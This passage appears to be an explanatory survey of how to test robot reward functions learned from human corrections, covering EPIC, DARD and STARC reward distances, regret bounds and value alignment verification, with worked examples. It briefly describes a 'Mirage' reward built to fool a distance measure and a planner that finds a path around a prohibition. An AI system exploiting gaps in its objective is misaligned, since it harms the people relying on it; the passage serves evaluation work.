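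The runs also have to be independent. If a planner always finds the same path in the same scene, repeating that scene adds no new cases. The count restarts after every correction, because the earlier clean runs tested a robot with a different objective. Choosing displays on which the candidate objectives disagree can expose a fault much sooner than random sampling, but the $3/n$ rule doesn't apply to cases chosen that way.

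### EPIC, a distance between rewards

Gleave and colleagues proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a three-step method for measuring the distance between two reward functions without training a policy on either.

1. It removes potential shaping, the changes to a reward that never affect the best policy. It replaces each reward $R(s,a,s')$, for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, with

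$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m,$$

where $m(x)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $x$ and landing in a random state, $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over random states, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

2. It draws many steps from a coverage distribution, which the tester chooses, and computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over those steps.

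3. It converts the correlation to a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for exactly opposite ones and about 0.71 for unrelated ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so the distance doesn't depend on scale, which is the correct behavior.

Shaping that raises the potential of $s$ lowers the reward for every step out of $s$ by the same amount, so the average reward for leaving $s$ drops by that amount too. The formula subtracts this average, which cancels the change. The term for $s'$ works the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

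Without this adjustment, harmless differences between rewards would look serious. In the earlier three-state example, the person's rewards for the three steps were −1, −0.2 and 0, and the shaped rewards were −1, −3.8 and 4. Both rewards always send the arm around the laptop, but their correlation is only 0.34, which gives a distance of 0.57. EPIC's distance between them is 0, provided that the shaped reward follows the shaping formula even for steps the arm can't take.

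Gleave and colleagues also give an example of the opposite mistake. On a small grid, two rewards lead to the same path along the middle row if every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, one of them makes it worth taking a penalty of 1 to walk along the top row, away from a cliff with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, but rollouts on the grid without slipping would have shown no difference.

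### The distance in the two-scene example

The two-scene task is small enough to work through the last two steps by hand, using each route's total score. After one push in scene A, the learned weights are −0.5 for the laptop and −0.5 for the right half of the table.

| Scene | Route | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Straight | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| A | Left | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| B | Straight | −1.0 | −0.5 |
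| B | Right | −0.2 | −0.7 |

Over scene A alone, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. This is weak evidence, because a correlation computed from two points with different scores is always 1 or -1. Any learned reward that ranks the left route first would give the same result.

Over all four routes, both columns average −0.6. The products of their deviations from that average add up to 0.24, and the correlation is

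$$\rho = \frac{0.24}{\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.34}} \approx 0.51,$$

for a distance of 0.49. Over scene B alone, the two objectives rank the routes in opposite orders, and the distance is 1.

Reward distances depend on which scenes the tester includes, just as rollouts depend on the choice of test cases. The same pair of objectives can therefore be measured as identical, moderately different or opposite. If scene B makes up only a twentieth of the coverage, the distance is 0.14, which might look like a small imperfection, but the robot still carries the cup over the laptop every time it encounters scene B.

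Scoring whole routes is also less reliable than EPIC, which compares single steps. Suppose both objectives add 10 points to every route in scene A and subtract 10 from every route in scene B. The robot's choices stay the same because it cannot choose the scene. But the large shared difference between scenes dominates the correlation, and the distance falls from 0.49 to 0.02. Gleave and colleagues tested the whole-route version as a baseline and proved that shaping can push its distance toward 0 or 1 when routes have different starting states.

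### What the coverage leaves out

The maze experiment shows how EPIC can be useful and how it can fail. A point had to move around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers measured each reward's distance from the true one under three kinds of coverage: random movement, an expert's movement and a mixture of the two. They then trained policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and scored them under the true reward.

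| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Score, original maze | Score, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from ratings of single steps | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Trained together with a policy, version 1 | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
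| Trained together with a policy, version 2 | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance in the original maze predicted good policies both there and in the maze with a moved wall. The studies of pushes lacked this kind of evidence, where the environment changes between the measurement and the test. The policies from the original maze would have run into the moved wall, but the rewards with small distances still produced good policies in the new maze.

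The researchers designed the last reward, Mirage, to mislead the distance measure. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Random movement seldom reaches that spot and the expert almost never does, so under those two kinds of coverage Mirage looks closer to the true reward than any learned reward. But a policy trained on Mirage fails completely. The difference showed up only under the mixture, which gets around the wall and then strays from the goal.

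A low error on sampled data can mislead for the same reason. Suppose a learned reward is right about 999 of an arm's 1,000 possible routes and greatly overrates the other one. A test on random routes finds an error rate of 0.1%, but a planner that maximizes the reward takes the overrated route every time. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error there are realistic data distributions under which a reward with that error produces a policy with high regret. Similar problems persist when training penalizes a policy for deviating from a trusted one. An accuracy figure such as the 97.6% in the feeding task therefore doesn't show by itself that the reward is fixed.

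Gleave and colleagues also derive a limit on the regret of following a learned reward $\hat R$ instead of the true reward $R$:

$$\text{regret} \leq \frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\, D(R,\hat R).$$

Here $\|R\|_2$ measures the size of the true reward. $K$ is large if the best policies often take steps that the coverage distribution seldom includes. The bound holds in environments the tester has never seen, as long as the coverage includes every step the best policies take there. If the coverage includes only scene A, no value of $K$ is large enough for scene B, so the bound doesn't apply there.

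Even where it applies, the bound is loose. $K$ is at least 1, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the bound multiplies the distance by at least 160 times the size of the reward. On a grid with 100 states and four actions, covering all steps evenly guarantees only that $K$ is at most 40,000. In practice, the bound is more useful as a reason to expect a link between distance and regret than as a way to certify a robot.

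### Steps that never happen

EPIC's first step pairs random states, whether or not the robot could move from one to the other. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The data used to learn a reward contains no such steps, so the learned reward's values for them are likely to be arbitrary, and those values affect the distance.

In one experiment, the reward was correct for every possible step and returned random noise for impossible ones. Policies trained on it did as well as any in the bouncing-balls task, but its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64.

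Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, replaces the random states with states the robot could actually reach:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m_T(s') - m_T(s) - \gamma\, k(s,s').$$

Here $m_T(x)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $x$ and landing where a model of the environment predicts, and $k(s,s')$ is the average reward for a step from a state within reach of $s$ to a state within reach of $s'$. The last two steps of the calculation are the same as in EPIC. DARD gave the reward with the noisy impossible steps a distance of 0, and it also did better with learned rewards on a simulated robot arm. A policy trained on a reward learned from ratings of single steps earned 82.3, about as much as one trained on the true reward, while a policy trained on a reward learned from comparisons earned only 32.8. Under random coverage, EPIC wrongly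 rated the reward learned from comparisons as closer to the true reward than the one learned from ratings (0.165 against 0.182), while DARD correctly rated it as farther away (0.064 against 0.050).

Those two DARD values are too close, though, for anyone to have predicted the difference in performance from them. DARD also needs a model of the environment, and its results hold only if the robot's surroundings keep working the same way after the test. Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD becomes sensitive to noise when all of a robot's available actions have nearly the same reward. This often happens with robots that choose a new action many times a second, since no single action brings the robot much closer to its goal.

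*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) addresses a related shortage of data. A grid of 10 by 10 cells has at least 10,000 pairs of starting and ending states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can experience fewer than 400 different steps. EPIC then computes its averages from a small, unrepresentative part of the transitions they should cover. EPIC cancels shaping only if the starting and ending states have the same average potential. In a sparse sample they may not, and the leftover shaping then distorts the distance.

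Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance adds further averages to the first step so that it tolerates more varied samples. They tested it in settings from small grids to the strategy game StarCraft II. In one experiment, they inferred rewards from the behavior of different agents and used the distance to identify which agent each reward came from. Rewards from the same agent were closer together, and rewards from different agents farther apart, than under earlier measures. This is encouraging for comparing behavior from limited recordings, but identifying which agent a reward came from is easier than establishing that the reward is safe to maximize.

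### A distance with bounds in both directions

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) objects to how EPIC's bound measures regret. The bound compares the lost reward with the size of the individual rewards, which can be enormous even if the robot's choices make very little difference to the total reward.

In an invented example, a robot arm repeatedly slides a cup across a slippery tray, and chance alone determines whether the cup stops on the left or the right. Two objectives both give 100 points for the left and −100 for the right. One adds a point for a gentle push, and the other for a hard push. Their rewards are almost perfectly correlated, so the EPIC distance between them is just 0.005. But the arm controls only the push, so with the wrong objective it chooses the wrong push every time.

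STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that avoids this. Each one removes potential shaping and averages over the chance outcomes of each action, then rescales the rewards to a common size and measures how far apart they are. One way to do the first part is

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\right],$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward that some fixed policy $\pi$ would earn from state $s$. The policy can be any policy, even random movement. In the tray example, the points for left and right average out, only the points for the push remain, and the two objectives come out as opposites.

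If $J(\pi)$ is the true reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average, and the learned reward $\hat R$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \leq U\left(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\right) d(R,\hat R)$$

for some constant $U$. The loss from moving to a policy that the learned reward prefers is therefore at most a fixed multiple of the distance, as a share of everything the robot could gain or lose. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives no bound of this kind, in any environment. They also prove a lower bound for STARC. If the distance is large, there really are two policies for which following the learned reward would cost a lot. Any other measure with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

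These guarantees are much stronger than EPIC's, but they hold separately for each environment because STARC depends on where actions lead. DARD has no known regret bound. Skalse and colleagues found that DARD's last term can still include impossible steps, so DARD can give a nonzero distance between rewards that match on everything the robot could do.

The researchers compared 223 distance measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the matching version of STARC, or 0.873 with a different way of measuring size. Combining EPIC's first step with an unsuitable choice for the other two lowered the correlation to only 0.052.

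In a test on a simulated robot arm, STARC correctly ranked four rewards by their distance from the true one, but it gave a shaped copy of the true reward a distance of 0.90 instead of 0. The exactly opposite reward scored 1.71. The researchers attribute the excess to sampling noise, which always adds to the distance. These distances can still be used to rank several rewards, but it is harder to tell from them whether one robot is fixed, because a perfect reward would also score 0.90.

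Computation time also matters. In a simple task with a point on a line, Gleave and colleagues computed all their EPIC distances in under two hours, and a rougher version took 17 seconds. STARC needs an estimate of $V^\pi$ first. Nyanhongo and colleagues argue that this requirement undermines the purpose of comparing rewards directly, since estimating those values can take about as much computation as training a policy. The objection has some force in large environments, but a tester only has to estimate the values for one fixed policy, not search for the best one.

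### Standing in for the true reward

All of these distances compare a learned reward with the true one. The teacher of a robot arm pushes the arm because they cannot write down the true reward. In the experiments, researchers avoid this problem by choosing the true reward themselves.

Gleave and colleagues suggest learning a stand-in from a large amount of human data and comparing other rewards with that. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in $R_P$ lies within $\epsilon$ of the true reward, then

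$$D(\hat R, R) \leq D(\hat R, R_P) + \epsilon.$$

This makes sense for a benchmark, where many researchers can share the effort of building one good stand-in. But someone has to know $\epsilon$, and measuring it requires the true reward again.

They also suggest learning rewards with several methods and grouping the results by distance. The rewards in a large group are more likely to be right, because different methods arrived at the same answer. But the methods can all make the same mistake if they learn from the same data. In the two-scene example, every method that learns from pushes in scene A could learn to penalize the right half of the table. The agreement would be more convincing if each method learned from different scenes or a different kind of feedback.

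Some useful comparisons don't involve the true reward. A tester can measure the distance between the robot's rewards before and after a correction. If the robot only stored a patch, this distance is 0 because the objective hasn't changed. In the two-scene example, the push in scene A moves the objective by 0.87 over the four routes, but this distance doesn't show whether the change was correct. A tester can also measure distances between objectives in the consistent set, scene by scene, to find where they still differ.

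### A driving test for robots

Value alignment verification checks whether a robot's choices are good enough under the person's reward, without measuring how far that reward is from the robot's own. Brown and colleagues compare it to a driving test, with a short list of questions that a tester can put to any robot.

A policy $\pi'$ is $\epsilon$-aligned if, from every state, it earns within $\epsilon$ of the most anyone could earn under the person's reward:

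$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi'}_R(s) \leq \epsilon \quad \text{for all } s.$$

With $\epsilon = 0$, this is the exact alignment defined near the start. To build a test for it, Brown and colleagues begin with the person's own preferences. Each pair of a good choice and a worse one gives a row of numbers, the features of the good choice minus those of the worse one. If $\Delta$ is the table of all these rows and $w'$ are the robot's weights, the robot passes if

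$$\Delta w' > 0,$$

meaning that every entry of the result is positive.

In the two-scene example, the features are the laptop, the right half and the extra path. The person prefers the left route in scene A and the right route in scene B, each to the straight one, so

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w' = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 \\ -0.5 \\ -0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta w' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ -0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

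The negative entry means the robot prefers the straight route in scene B, so it fails. Because the inequality is strict, a robot with all its weights at zero fails too, although its reward is consistent with any behavior.

Brown and colleagues prove that exact verification is possible without seeing the weights if the robot reveals its reward in chosen states, its estimates of future reward, or its preferences between trajectories. With $k$ features, at most $k$ reward values are enough. Many rows of $\Delta$ are usually redundant, so the tester needs to ask few questions. In a grid with a goal, some land and some water, two questions are enough to test any rational robot: whether it prefers reaching the goal to crossing more land, and whether it prefers land to water.

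The proof requires that the robot always act on its stated reward, and that this reward be a weighted sum of features the robot shares with the person. It also covers only the environment used to build the test. The earlier robot with a laptop weight of −0.3 passes both rows of the two-scene test, yet it crosses the laptop when going around would add a two-unit detour. The test therefore needs separate rows for each kind of environment that matters.

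When a tester can only ask a robot what it would do in a given state, the guarantee no longer holds and the tester has to choose states by heuristics. Brown and colleagues tried critical states, but picked them using the person's reward, so a mistaken robot did not decide which states were critical. This produced many redundant questions. A method that looks for the trajectories most informative about the person's reward was nearly always right with fewer questions.

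All of this assumes that the person's reward is available. For people who can't write theirs down, Brown and colleagues build the test from their answers to questions such as which of two drives they prefer. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions the person had answered. Accuracy improved little after 50 answers. In a pilot study with real people's answers, the test was 72% accurate. Inconsistent answers probably account for part of the gap, along with features that only approximate what people care about.

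The answers can also have the same gaps as corrections. If everyone who helps build the test compares only scenes with the laptop on the right, the test will pass a robot that avoids the right half of the table rather than the laptop.

### Which test answers which question

The choice of test depends on what the tester wants to know and can get access to.

| Question | Test | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
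| Did the correction change the objective? | Distance between the rewards before and after | Access to the robot's reward |
| How often does the robot fail in ordinary use? | Rollouts in many independent held-out cases | A fair sample of ordinary cases |
| Did a bad run come from the reward or from training? | Both policies' scores under the learned reward | A second policy that does the task well |
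| Would other policies trained on this reward also do well here? | STARC, or DARD without a known bound | A stand-in for the true reward, and steps sampled from the environment or a model of it |
| Would the reward still work if actions led elsewhere? | EPIC with broad coverage | A stand-in, and sensible reward values even for steps that are impossible now |
| Does the robot share the person's preferences in known environments? | Value alignment verification | The person's preferences, shared features and a rational robot |

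Every test that compares rewards can fail to detect a missing feature. If the robot has no feature for laptops and the stand-in reward uses the same list of features, the learned reward may match the stand-in perfectly. Rollouts with real laptops can reveal the problem, as can Bobu and colleagues' estimate of whether the known features explain a person's push.

A plan that gets around a prohibition needs a different test, because the robot's reward hasn't changed and the fault appears only when its planner finds a gap in the prohibition. The tester should run the rollouts with the strongest planner the robot will ever use, since a weaker one may not find the path along the laptop's edge.
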